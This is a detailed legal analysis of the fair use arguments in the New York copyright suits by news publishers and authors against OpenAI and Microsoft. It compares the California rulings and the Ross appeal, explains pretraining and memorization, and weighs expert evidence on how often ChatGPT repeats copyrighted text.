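Chhabria then discussed at length an argument that the authors had barely made, that "market dilution" could defeat fair use. A model can produce endless books that compete with human ones without copying them. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because no child can turn out countless competing books in a fraction of the time it takes to write one. He did not expect famous writers to suffer much, but Publishers Weekly reported that he thought the flood of books could stop "the next Agatha Christie" from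 getting noticed. This reasoning is less helpful to New York authors such as Grisham and Martin, who are already famous.

Chhabria expected that plaintiffs with better evidence of market effects would often win. But the thirteen authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or their own motion, and they had no meaningful evidence of it, so Meta won. Chhabria's support for the theory was dicta, a remark that did not decide the case, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) noted on the day of the ruling. Alsup's rejection of the theory was part of his holding, because he had assumed that the competing works would appear. OpenAI can therefore say that the only holding on dilution in the two cases is in its favour, although Chhabria gave the question far more thought.

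Chhabria treated Meta's downloads from shadow libraries as part of the training. He said the downloads could still count against Meta if they had helped keep the libraries going, but the authors suing Meta offered no evidence of this. The authors suing OpenAI have tried to supply such evidence with a report on piracy by their expert Mark Seeley. Chhabria did not rule on a separate claim about Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks, where people exchange files directly, because neither side had asked him to.

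Chhabria said his ruling did not establish that Meta's training was lawful in general. The case was not a class action, so the ruling affected only thirteen people. Within days he rejected the authors' claim that Meta had removed copyright information from their books. He reasoned in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* that this claim failed because the copying was fair use on the evidence presented. The news publishers have a similar claim against OpenAI, and they could lose it along with the argument over training if Stein follows Chhabria's reasoning.

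### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Copyright owners have had more success against Ross Intelligence, a legal research company that has since closed. Ross built a search engine that answered a lawyer's question with passages from court opinions. It trained the search engine on about 25,000 memos that a contractor wrote, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service.

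In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas, hearing the case in a Delaware trial court, ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* calls it the first US ruling on fair use and AI training data. Bibas stressed that Ross's tool was not generative, meaning it did not write anything new, and Alsup declined to follow him for that reason. Alsup preferred *White v. West*, a 2014 decision from Stein's court that found fair use. But that case was about companies that copied lawyers' briefs into searchable databases, which are hardly closer to a chatbot than Ross's search engine was.

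The Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026, 25 days after the New York motions. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use and AI training. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw, hoped to replace it, and won over some of the law firms that used it. She described the training as an intermediate step in building a legal research service and called the use "minimally transformative at best", in passages quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

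The publishers could use this reasoning. Alsup and Chhabria concentrated on what a model does with a book during training, and found it very different from reading. Montgomery-Reeves looked at the product that the training was for. If Stein does the same, he will be comparing a newspaper with a chatbot that answers questions about the news, and those are much more alike. The Third Circuit also gave weight to a licensing market that Alsup and Chhabria would not have counted. According to Mills, it found that a market for headnotes as training text was developing quickly, partly because Thomson Reuters was training its own products on them, even though no outside company had bought a licence.

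But Ross's engine did only what Westlaw does, whereas people use ChatGPT for many purposes, from writing code to drafting wedding toasts. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court emphasized that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expected litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also pointed out that headnotes involve relatively little creativity. This helps the New York plaintiffs, because Ross lost even though the material it copied was closer to bare fact than novels or most newspaper articles are.

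### Which decisions Stein has to follow

Stein must follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit. Alsup and Chhabria are trial judges, so their rulings do not bind any other judge. They sit in the same court and disagreed within two days of each other. The Third Circuit is an appeals court, but its decisions bind trial judges only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Stein can adopt reasoning from any of these cases if he finds it persuasive.

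Ziff Davis is a partial exception because it originally sued OpenAI in Delaware. Stein applies Second Circuit law to its claims during the pretrial stage. If any of those claims return to Delaware for trial, the judge there would have to follow Third Circuit law on any fair use question still open.

Stein must follow Supreme Court decisions such as *Warhol* and *Google v. Oracle*, and Second Circuit decisions such as Google Books, *Texaco* and *Hachette*. None of them involved a language model. The California rulings draw on some of the same cases, which makes them easier to use and to check in New York. For example, Alsup compared Claude's filters to Google's limits on how much of a book its search tool displayed. He also set aside *Texaco*'s treatment of licence fees, saying that it concerned a right the law already gave to copyright owners. Because *Texaco* binds Stein, he must decide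 whether Alsup read it correctly.

### How each side uses the California rulings

OpenAI (2026) describes Judges Alsup and Chhabria as the only judges to have ruled on pretraining language models with copyrighted books. That was accurate when OpenAI filed its motion, since the Ross case concerned a search engine. Neither Alsup's nor Chhabria's ruling was a win for copyright holders on training, so the publishers and authors rely on particular passages from the two opinions.

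| Issue | OpenAI and Microsoft | Publishers and authors |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of training | Both judges found training on books highly transformative | The publishers dispute that training was transformative and want Stein to apply Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedents |
| Pirated books | Chhabria treated the downloads as part of training; Alsup ruled against a permanent library, which OpenAI says it never built | The authors quote Alsup's remark that pirating books on sale is always infringing |
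| Market harm | Alsup held that competition from new, non-infringing works does not count | The publishers cite Chhabria's warning that news markets may be more exposed |

According to Axios, the publishers also argue that the California cases differ from theirs because the plaintiffs there did not show that the models' outputs competed with their work. This is a good answer to *Kadrey*, where Chhabria ruled for Meta largely because the authors had no such evidence. It is a weaker answer to *Bartz*, because Alsup assumed that Claude's outputs would compete with the authors' books and decided that this made no difference. To overcome his ruling, the publishers need to show that ChatGPT gives users their protected wording or persuade Stein that Alsup was wrong about competition.

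The California cases also involved books rather than news. That difference helps OpenAI on the second factor, which both judges counted against Anthropic and Meta because the books were expressive.

The passage in *Kadrey* that most helps the publishers is Chhabria's suggestion that a model able to report accurately on current events could greatly harm the market for print news. No news publisher was a party to the case and he had no evidence about newspapers, so this too was a remark rather than a holding. It also applies better to live search than to training, because a model's knowledge ends with its training data and a chatbot can report this morning's news only by fetching it from the web. The publishers seek summary judgment on that kind of copying only against Microsoft.

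## Whether training on copyrighted text is transformative

The first fair use factor depends on what OpenAI was doing when it trained its models on books and articles. OpenAI and Microsoft say it was extracting patterns of language, which nobody owns. The authors and publishers say it was building products that write stories and report news. Both descriptions are partly true, and much of the argument over precedent is about which one Judge Stein should use.

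### The pretraining loop

OpenAI describes pretraining in detail to prove its purpose. Before training, OpenAI removes duplicates from the collected text, converts the words into tokens and cuts the result into excerpts long enough to give each word some context. A model can have trillions of parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and they start out random.

In each round of training, the program predicts the next word of a randomly chosen excerpt. In OpenAI's "drink red wine with" example, it gave "beef" a 20 percent probability. The gap between the predictions and the actual next word is called the training loss, and the program adjusts the parameters to reduce it. It repeats this millions of times with different excerpts.

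Developers usually calculate the loss for one word as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the next word is "beef" and the model gave it a probability of 20 percent, the loss is about 1.6. If the adjustments raise the probability to 30 percent, the loss falls to about 1.2. It would reach zero only if the probability were 100 percent.

OpenAI argues that it took nothing protected by copyright when it trained its models. It says that a model doesn't store the excerpts, and that each one changes the parameters slightly, so that grammar, common facts and familiar phrases build up. But OpenAI accepts that a model can memorize a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data.

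The authors describe the same loop as a way of making the model reproduce its training text more reliably. The Authors Guild quotes a statement in an OpenAI presentation that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" that text. The arithmetic supports the authors' description of any single training step, because the loss is lowest when the model predicts the writer's exact next word.

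OpenAI responds by pointing to its test set, a portion of the text that it keeps out of training. It periodically measures how well the model predicts this text, and it says this score, called the test loss, is its main measure of how pretraining is going. Its lawyers compare the training loss to a student's score on a practice exam with an answer key, and the test loss to the score on the real exam. A model that had only memorized its training text would do badly on the test set. This is good evidence that OpenAI wanted its models to generalize, since a company that wanted copies would have no reason to run the test, but it doesn't show what OpenAI wanted to use those models for.

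Once trained, the model writes by predicting one word at a time. Given "she served beef and", it might add "carrots", then use the longer phrase to predict the next word, and so on until it has "she served beef and carrots with a glass of red wine". OpenAI cites this process as evidence that ChatGPT's answers are new text, a point it needs for the third and fourth fair use factors as well as the first. OpenAI then trains the model further to answer questions and refuse unsafe requests, which supports its claim that the finished product is a general assistant, useful for many tasks unrelated to books.

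### The precedents OpenAI and Microsoft rely on

The closest precedent is the Google Books case. As Microsoft recounts it, Google scanned 20 million books and kept an image of every page. People could search the collection for a word and see up to three snippets of three lines each. By combining snippets, the plaintiffs' experts recovered 16 percent of a book. The Second Circuit still called the search function "highly transformative" and found that the snippets made it more useful. Microsoft argues that if Google could copy books to build a search tool, OpenAI could copy them to build a tool with far more uses. OpenAI adds that Google displayed copied text on purpose, whereas ChatGPT is designed not to do so.

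OpenAI also relies on a less famous part of the opinion, about researchers using Google's collection to study word frequencies, syntax and literary style across many books. OpenAI reads the court as saying that this research did not implicate the authors' copyrights. The ruling is the closest precedent to pretraining, because in both cases a program looks for patterns across a huge number of books. But unlike Google's researchers, who got statistics about language, OpenAI's users get generated text.

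A year before Google Books, in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*, the same court approved a searchable database of scanned books run by university libraries. OpenAI cites it alongside a Fourth Circuit decision that let a company copy thousands of student essays to build a plagiarism detector. But the court also said in *HathiTrust* that "an invaluable contribution to the progress of science" is not enough to make copying transformative. The Authors Guild quotes this against the companies, and it is a good answer to Microsoft's point that language models have many uses.

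Two Ninth Circuit cases concern copies that customers never saw. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a game company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games work on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), Connectix copied PlayStation software for a similar reason. Both companies copied protected code to reach unprotected elements, and both won, although the court thought Connectix's product only "modestly" transformative. Microsoft says OpenAI in effect reverse-engineered the components of language. The comparison is clever but loose, because Accolade had to get facts about Sega's console from Sega's code, while the rules of English are in every book, including books whose copyright has expired.

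*Google v. Oracle* (2021) is the defendants' best precedent for considering what people create with a new tool. Google copied about 11,500 lines of Oracle's Java code word for word into Android, its phone operating system. The lines let programmers call up ready-made programs, and Google used them partly for the same purpose as Oracle. The Supreme Court found fair use because the copying helped programmers make new products. But it also described the copied code as "bound together with uncopyrightable ideas", which might be true of a table of sports results but is not true of a novel.

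The most recent Second Circuit decision OpenAI cites is *Romanova v. Amilus* (2025). Judge Pierre Leval, who also wrote the Google Books opinion, listed the justifications for copying that courts have accepted. One is that the copier provided a valuable public service "without allowing public access to the copy". OpenAI says this describes training, because it keeps its training data private. But the copier in *Romanova*, a company that had put a photographer's picture on its website, lost because the court found no justification for the copying. The authors cite the same opinion for the rule that every fair use defence, not only one based on parody, needs a justification.

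### Why the plaintiffs say the product matters

OpenAI reads the cases as allowing someone to copy whole works to build something new, as long as the public doesn't get the works themselves. The authors and publishers want Stein to also consider whether the new product competes with the originals.

They rely mainly on *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court treated transformation as a matter of degree and substitution for the original as the central concern. The Court explained that whether using an image is fair depends on the particular use. Andy Warhol's paintings of soup cans comment on consumer culture, but the result might be different if a soup company used one as its logo. When a copy serves nearly the same purpose as the original, or might replace it, the copier needs a stronger reason for copying that particular work.

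The Authors Guild says OpenAI wanted its models to replace authors. It relies mainly on evidence about Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing. The authors say he regarded the displacement of writers as "acceptable economic disruption". In 2025, while George R.R. Martin was suing OpenAI, Gogineni tweeted that his "research mission" was for GPT models to write the last two books of Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*.

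This evidence could matter because Chhabria wrote in a footnote in *Kadrey* that the first factor would favour authors if a developer had designed its model to write competing works, even works that copied nothing. He found no sign that Meta had done so. But Gogineni's tweets came after OpenAI had trained all seven models in the case, and one employee's ambitions are weak evidence of why the company collected books in 2018.

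The authors may have better evidence from May 2020. They say that just before the release of GPT-3, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's head of policy, bluntly admitted what machine-written books would do to authors' work, but his words are redacted. He may only have been predicting that the product would hurt authors, which is different from building it for that purpose.

The authors also argue that OpenAI wanted their books for the quality of the writing. They say better prose in the training data produces better prose from the model, and they quote an OpenAI engineer who thought a model's performance was "determined by your dataset, nothing else". Microsoft replies that nobody owns good English or insightful ideas, however useful they are for training. It compares OpenAI to an English professor who uses a stanza of "Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird" to teach perspective, and argues that the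 lesson is no less fair because the poem is a good example.

But the professor quotes one stanza, while OpenAI copied entire books. Microsoft's argument still holds for general features such as style and sentence structure, which copyright does not protect. The authors have a stronger argument where a model has kept their words in order, so this part of the dispute depends on how much the models memorized.

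The publishers argue that the chatbots do the same job as their articles because the chatbots answer questions. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) quotes a passage from their brief that cites Microsoft's own lead counsel as saying that the advantage of chatbots is that they are "actually designed to answer your question" instead of supplying links. The publishers repeated the argument in their October opposition.

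OpenAI replies that nobody owns facts. The publishers' argument, like Chhabria's remark about print news, fits live web search better than training. However, a model trained on Times articles from 1941 might answer a question that would otherwise have sent someone to the paper's archive.

The authors point out that the Second Circuit has rejected fair use for other useful services. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts so that its subscribers could search them and watch as many clips as they liked. Fox News sued and won in 2018, and the court noted that helping people do research does not by itself make a use transformative. The Internet Archive also lost over its free scanned books. But those services let people watch the broadcasts and read the books, and OpenAI cites both decisions to show what it does not do. The decisions help the plaintiffs only to the extent that ChatGPT repeats their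 text. All the experts who searched real conversations found that this was very rare.

The ruling against Ross Intelligence is more useful to the plaintiffs. Ross's customers saw passages from court opinions, never the headnotes it had copied. Bloomberg Government's *AI Fair-Use Ruling Lays First Marker as OpenAI, Meta Cases Loom* reported that Judge Bibas nevertheless found the copying not transformative because it was for a competing product. The author plaintiffs cited his ruling in September, a few weeks before the Third Circuit upheld it. Neither ruling binds Stein, but Ross is a counterexample to the idea that copying is safe if the public never sees the copies.

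### Whether OpenAI needed these works

A copier can justify taking a work by showing that the new purpose reasonably required copying it. A parodist, for example, has to imitate the original for the joke to work. The Authors Guild says OpenAI and Microsoft can't show anything similar, because the companies acknowledge that they could have built a working general-purpose model without *A Game of Thrones* or Stacy Schiff's biography of Cleopatra. According to PayAuthors, the publishers make the same argument about news in their October opposition, where they say the defendants' own experts admit the models could have learned to generalize without it.

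The authors cite Stein's own 2001 decision in *Byrne v. British Broadcasting Corp.* The BBC had recorded a copyrighted song as the soundtrack for part of a broadcast about Irish politics. Stein wrote that the BBC could not win on the first factor if there were "equally informative non-infringing alternatives", even if the recording had been part of an effort to report news. The authors say OpenAI had alternatives too, because a developer can train a language model on any large body of text, including works in the public domain.

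OpenAI's best answer is Alsup's point in *Bartz* that any one book was about as reasonable to use as another. Otherwise each author in turn could say that the model would have worked without their book, leaving the developer with no books. This answers the argument about *A Game of Thrones* well, but not the argument that OpenAI could have left out copyrighted books altogether. Whether a model trained that way would have been nearly as good is a factual question, and redactions hide much of the evidence on it.

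The authors say their books were unnecessary but made the models much better at writing. OpenAI says it needed an enormous amount of text but that each book contributed almost nothing. Neither position is contradictory, but each side has to be careful not to overstate its first claim, which could weaken its second.

The comparison with Google Books is weakest on whether each work had to be copied. Google had a reason to scan each title because a search tool can't find a book that isn't in it, but a language model doesn't need any particular book. Google's tool also told people about books and could lead them to buy one, whereas a chatbot's answer may leave them with no reason to look further. The comparison is much stronger for the copying itself. Google was also a commercial company that copied millions of entire books without permission, kept the files and gave the public something other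 than the books.

Stein's conclusion may depend on whether he considers only the training or also what it was used to build. Microsoft argues that the ultimate purpose of the training was to create a new technology for communication and the spread of knowledge. By the same reasoning, the publishers can ask him to consider ChatGPT and Copilot, as the Third Circuit considered Ross's finished product. Training probably still counts as transformative under Second Circuit law, because those products do so much that no newspaper or novel does. But under *Warhol*, Stein could find it less transformative than Alsup and Chhabria did, and then require less proof of harm before ruling against OpenAI.

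### Commercial purpose

OpenAI set up its for-profit company before it trained GPT-3, the oldest model in the case. The Authors Guild says OpenAI is now preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, and that Microsoft has invested $13 billion in it. The authors argue that even a transformative use must be weighed against its commercial nature, which counts for more when the product might replace the original.

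Nobody disputes that OpenAI and Microsoft are in business to make money, but they argue that this matters little. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court found fair use even though the copying had helped Google make "a vast amount of money". In *Swatch v. Bloomberg* (2014), the Second Circuit found it fair for Bloomberg to give paying subscribers a recording of the watchmaker's conference call with analysts. The court gave Bloomberg's profits little weight because the recording added almost nothing to the value of its service. OpenAI says each book was likewise a tiny part of its training data.

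That reasoning applies better to one recording than to a training set. Losing any single book would not affect ChatGPT's revenue, but OpenAI could not sell ChatGPT if it lost the entire collection.

Microsoft relies on a statement in Google Books that a commercial motive should not outweigh a convincing transformative purpose when the use does not significantly compete with the original. The plaintiffs deny that either condition is met here. A commercial motive is therefore unlikely to decide the case by itself. OpenAI's profits will probably count little against it unless Stein finds that the models compete with books or news.

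### Factual news and creative books

The news and books cases differ most on the second fair use factor, the nature of the copied work. OpenAI says the articles are published and highly factual, and quotes a copyright treatise's statement that newspapers "typically contain little expression". Its examples are "Sports Results" from 13 July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of Colorado snow totals from October 2023.

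Copyright gives such items little if any protection. But OpenAI chose these three from more than 10.8 million. Newspapers also publish columns, criticism and long investigations, in which the writing is much of what readers pay for. The factor probably favours OpenAI for the news articles overall, though less than OpenAI's examples suggest. It should favour OpenAI least for the articles hardest to replace with a list of facts.

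The authors have a clear advantage on the second factor, which concerns the kind of work copied. Alsup and Chhabria both counted it against the developers. The authors quote the Second Circuit's statement in the Internet Archive case that fiction and nonfiction books alike contain expression "close to the core" of what copyright protects. OpenAI replies that the books were already published, which helps its case, and that it copied them only for their non-expressive patterns. The second reply repeats its argument on the first factor.

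The second fair use factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, may not matter much. The Second Circuit said in Google Books that this factor has rarely played a significant role in fair use cases, and Google won even though many of the books it scanned were creative.

### Copying whole works

On the third factor, the amount taken, Microsoft accepts that training uses full copies. The authors say this weighs heavily against fair use, especially since OpenAI didn't need their books. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reported that the publishers, in their October opposition, accuse the companies of wanting a world where they can freely copy entire articles.

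Second Circuit law is better for the defendants on this factor than the plaintiffs suggest. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the court let a publisher reproduce entire concert posters, at a reduced size, in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. In *Google Books*, the court said that the amount copied matters less than the amount the public can see. Microsoft adds that developers of leading models disclosed training sets of 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and about 18 trillion by late 2024. Cutting every book to a few chapters would make it harder to reach such totals and would remove the long passages from which a model learns how distant parts of a text relate.

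Microsoft also argues that training isn't an "unchanged" use of a book because it breaks the text into tokens. This argument is weak because the tokens keep all the words in their original order, and a computer can turn them back into readable text. The conversion is closer to a change of file format than to a new work. The defendants have a better argument in how the program then uses the text to adjust the parameters.

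If Stein follows Google Books, the third factor will depend mostly on how much text reaches users. OpenAI says that even when the publishers' experts tried to force its models to repeat articles, they recovered on average less than 4.4 percent of each article that yielded any text, compared with the 16 percent of a book in Google Books. But a few articles could have come out almost complete even with an average that low, so Stein will need to look at the individual results too.

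## How often ChatGPT repeats articles and books word for word

Experts for both sides have searched millions of real ChatGPT conversations for passages from the articles and books in the lawsuits, and all found very few. They got more text out of the models in tests designed to extract it. OpenAI uses the results to argue that training was transformative, that the public sees almost none of what it copied, and that ChatGPT doesn't replace the originals. The publishers say OpenAI spoiled the main sample of conversations, and they have asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on it.

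### Why models memorize some passages

A language model has memorized a passage when its parameters encode the passage's exact words in order. Given the opening words, the model may reproduce the rest, which researchers call regurgitation. OpenAI says repetition in the training data is a major cause. A single copy of a passage changes the parameters only slightly, and training on other texts can undo the change, but hundreds of copies repeatedly push the parameters in the same direction.

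Pretraining cannot distinguish text that anyone may use from text under copyright. A model can memorize "the grass is always greener" and the opening of the Gettysburg Address because they appear all over the internet. It can memorize a paragraph of a bestselling novel for the same reason, if enough reviews and fan sites quote it. The risk of word-for-word repetition is therefore greatest for popular books and widely copied articles, and much smaller for an obscure novel that appeared in the training data once.

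### How OpenAI tries to prevent repetition

OpenAI's most direct remedy is to remove duplicates before training, which it began doing by 2019, for GPT-2. For GPT-3 it added a "fuzzy" method that also detects near-copies, such as two versions of a page that differ by a few words. For later models it also looked for long phrases that recur in otherwise different documents, such as a passage quoted in many book reviews.

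It also chooses training settings that discourage memorization. The program works through an entire training set before it repeats any excerpt. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, which makes it harder for a small group of parameters to hold a passage. Weight decay shrinks the parameters toward zero, so a pattern tends to fade unless the data keeps reinforcing it.

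After pretraining, OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse requests for copyrighted text. It says its internal evaluations showed this training to be "enormously successful", but a model that refuses may still have memorized the text.

The last safeguard checks ChatGPT's answers as the model writes them. Comparing every answer with trillions of words of training data would take too long, so OpenAI uses a Bloom filter, a compact way of testing whether something is on a list. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a sequence of words to the list, the program runs it through several formulas that each produce a position in the row, then changes the bits at those positions to one. To check a sequence from an answer, it runs the same formulas and looks at the bits in the resulting positions. If any of them is still zero, the sequence is definitely not on the list.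 If they are all one, it probably is, although other sequences could have set those bits. For example, a filter with ten bits for each listed sequence and seven formulas would wrongly match about one unlisted sequence in 120.

A Bloom filter catches every exact copy of a sequence on its list. But OpenAI listed only sequences that its internal tests had found more prone to regurgitation, so the filter can't stop passages those tests overlooked. A standard Bloom filter also misses a sequence if even one word has changed.

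These safeguards help OpenAI because the Second Circuit credited Google for the limits it built into its book search. They also confirm that the models memorized some text, since otherwise OpenAI would have had nothing to filter. This does little damage under *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where the court relied on the fact that nothing infringing reached users. OpenAI therefore needs to show how well the safeguards work.

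### What the experts found in real conversations

The main evidence is a sample of 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, which contain about 95 million answers. The results below come from OpenAI's briefs, including results that OpenAI attributes to the plaintiffs' experts.

| Whose expert | Sample | What counted as a match | Result | Rate per billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, news | 20 million conversations | Verbatim text from any of the publishers' articles | 24 (0.00012%) | 1,200 |
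| The Times and Daily News group | ChatGPT logs | Regurgitation of their articles, by their experts' method | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
| Ziff Davis | ChatGPT logs | The same for its articles, by its expert's method | 0.00002% | 200 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | ChatGPT logs | The same for its articles, by its expert's method | 0.000008% | 80 |
| The Intercept | ChatGPT logs | The same for its articles, by its expert's method | 0.000002% | 20 |
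| OpenAI, books | 20 million conversations | Verbatim or near-verbatim text from the 212 books | 14 (0.00007%) | 700 |
| Authors | 108 million conversations, some of them the same | Text from the books, by a different method from OpenAI's | 31 (0.00003%) | 290 |

The two sides' results for news are close. The publishers' four rates add up to 0.00014 percent, slightly more than the 0.00012 percent that OpenAI reports for all the publishers together. The sum is only a rough check because the experts may have used different samples. The Intercept's rate, for instance, is too low to have come from 20 million conversations, since a single match among that many would be 0.000005 percent. (A search of Microsoft Copilot's records also produced a count of 24, but that is a separate finding about a different product.)

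Counts this small depend partly on luck. Another 20 million conversations chosen in the same way might contain 18 matches or 30. The 95 percent range for a count of 24 is about 15 to 36, or 770 to 1,800 cases per billion conversations. This range accounts for chance, but not for a biased sample or matches that the search missed.

Even a very low rate can produce many instances on a service as large as ChatGPT. In a July motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say OpenAI put tens of billions of consumer conversations into compressed storage after the Times sued. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, every ten billion conversations would include about 12,000 that repeat one of the publishers' articles word for word.

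Most of the repeated passages are short, however. OpenAI gives two figures for the longest verbatim passage in the news searches, 29 words and 43 words, presumably from different analyses. Either is only a sentence or two, and few people would cancel a subscription because ChatGPT gave them that much of an article. Of the 14 passages from books, 12 were no longer than 32 words, and the other two were 67 and 122 words.

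OpenAI adds that none of the 14 passages made up more than 0.017 percent of a book. For the longest passage, at 122 words, to meet that limit, the book would need at least about 718,000 words, more than twice the length of *A Game of Thrones*. Either the book was exceptionally long or one of the figures is wrong, though a corrected percentage would almost certainly still be tiny.

### What a rate per conversation leaves out

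OpenAI divides the number of matches by all conversations, including those about recipes, homework and code. Most users never ask for anything a newspaper has published, so the rate would be low even if ChatGPT often repeated articles to the few who did.

In December 2025, during an earlier dispute, OpenAI (2025) told Judge Stein that the publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations were specifically relevant to their claims or articles. In a sample of 20 million, that would be only 200 to 1,200 conversations. If all 24 matches are among them, ChatGPT repeated an article in between 2 and 12 percent of the relevant conversations. This calculation is crude and partly circular, because a conversation that repeats an article is relevant for that very reason. But the resulting rate is at least 16,000 times higher than OpenAI's, which is based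 on the same 24 matches.

Stein can judge how much copied text ChatGPT has given users from the total number of matches and their length, both of which favour OpenAI. The relevant conversations are a better guide to whether someone looking for an article can get it from ChatGPT instead of the publisher. Even in those conversations, the passages are short, which suggests that users who got a match rarely got a usable substitute for the article.

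The searches measured only verbatim or nearly verbatim repetition, so they would miss the close paraphrases and detailed summaries that the publishers also complain about. A match alone doesn't show whether ChatGPT memorized the words in training or fetched the article from the web, and the fair use arguments about those two kinds of copying differ.

The 20 million conversations come only from the consumer version of ChatGPT. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI destroyed virtually all its records from the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, and says it does not control the records of business customers. It also deleted billions of consumer conversations that users had erased or chosen not to save. These missing conversations might not resemble the rest. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that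 in June 2025 Stein called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. He was deciding whether OpenAI had to keep the data, and did not find that users had actually done this.

### What the experts could extract

Both sides also tested the models directly. The results are better evidence of what the models memorized, but they are less representative of what ordinary users see.

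OpenAI's expert chose 710 of the publishers' articles at random and gave the models prompts about them. He found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 answers. This is good evidence that simply asking about an article rarely produces its text, but a sample of 710 can't rule out uncommon cases. Even if the same prompts would work on 0.4 percent of all 10.8 million articles, which is more than 40,000 articles, a random sample of 710 would have about a 6 percent chance of including none of them.

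He then tried to force the models to repeat 19 articles, one from each of the publishers' outlets. With more than 9,400 prompts, he recovered an average of 2.3 percent of their text, which would be about 18 words of an 800-word article. The average may not represent the whole collection, because the Times owns 56 percent of the articles in the case but only one of the 19 he tested.

Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis ran much larger tests. They used more than 250 million prompts, some on models that OpenAI does not offer to the public, with settings that ChatGPT users can't change. OpenAI says the experts recovered text from less than 2.6 percent of those publishers' articles, and that when they recovered any text from an article, it was on average less than 4.4 percent of that article.

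Those publishers own between 6 million and 10.8 million of the articles in the collection, so even just under 2.6 percent would be roughly 155,000 to 280,000 articles. The average would stay below 4.4 percent even if three in every hundred articles were reproduced in full, as long as the others each had no more than about 1.4 percent of their text reproduced.

The number of prompts per article probably affected the results too. OpenAI's expert used almost 500. If the publishers' experts tested every article, their 250 million prompts would have averaged only 23 to 41 per article. More prompts might have produced text from more articles, so the models may have memorized text from more than 2.6 percent of them.

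The authors' expert tried more than 5.3 million prompts on the books and got some of their text in about 28,000 attempts, or 0.53 percent. Only three of the passages were longer than 300 words, roughly a page, and all three came from George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. The longest was 1,899 consecutive words, about six pages.

OpenAI points out that anyone can read this passage in Amazon's free Kindle sample of the book. That weakens the case for market harm, because readers can already get those pages without buying the book. It may also help explain why the model memorized them, if other websites have copied the sample. OpenAI cites *Kadrey v. Meta* as a close parallel, but the most anyone got Meta's model to reproduce in that case was 50 words, far fewer than OpenAI's model reproduced here.

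OpenAI argues that no ordinary user would do what the experts did, and that the techniques used on the books don't work in ChatGPT at all. This is a strong answer to any claim that the tests prove lost sales, but a weaker one to the claim that the models contain copies of protected text, because a model that can produce six pages of a novel must have encoded them somehow. Stein could accept that the models contain copies and still find fair use, as Alsup did after assuming that Anthropic's models had memorized whole books.

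### The comparison with Google Books

In the Google Books case, the plaintiffs' experts recovered 16 percent of a book. OpenAI compares that with its own figure of 0.62 percent for *A Game of Thrones*, or 1,899 of the book's 305,507 words. To match the 16 percent, the authors' expert would have needed to recover about 49,000 words.

The two percentages measure different things, because the 16 percent is the total that Google's opponents collected from many separate searches, while the 0.62 percent is one unbroken passage. A fair comparison would add up everything the authors' expert extracted from *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI says the experts extracted far less than 16 percent of any book, which is easy to believe since only three passages were over 300 words, but its brief doesn't give the total.

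Continuity also matters to a reader. The Second Circuit approved of the snippets partly because they were small and scattered at random. Reading six consecutive pages of a novel is much more like reading the book than reading the same number of words in fragments. But anyone could get Google's snippets by typing a word into a search box, and the court thought the labour of assembling them would cost more than the book. Millions of prompts would cost far more. The comparison therefore favours OpenAI for books, even after allowing for the mismatch in the figures.

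This is less certain for news. News articles are short, so a few sentences can be a large part of one, and the opening sentences often contain what most readers want. An average of 4.4 percent is well below 16 percent, but each article has its own copyright, so the average doesn't determine how Stein should treat the articles ChatGPT repeated the most text from.

### How the plaintiffs got the conversations

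The publishers first asked for ChatGPT conversations related to their articles in May 2024. OpenAI replied that it stored its records in compressed form and would have to unpack billions of them before it could search them. In January 2025 the publishers asked for an order to stop deletions, and on 13 May Magistrate Judge Wang told OpenAI to keep all output data that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had chosen to erase. OpenAI objected that the order violated users' privacy, but Stein upheld it in June.

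The order for OpenAI to keep everything lasted a few months. *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, an article by the law firm Duane Morris, says that Wang approved an agreement in October that ended that continuing duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside.

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, then asked Wang for 120 million, and finally agreed to OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In August 2025, the publishers chose the conversations from a list that showed limited information about each, such as its date.

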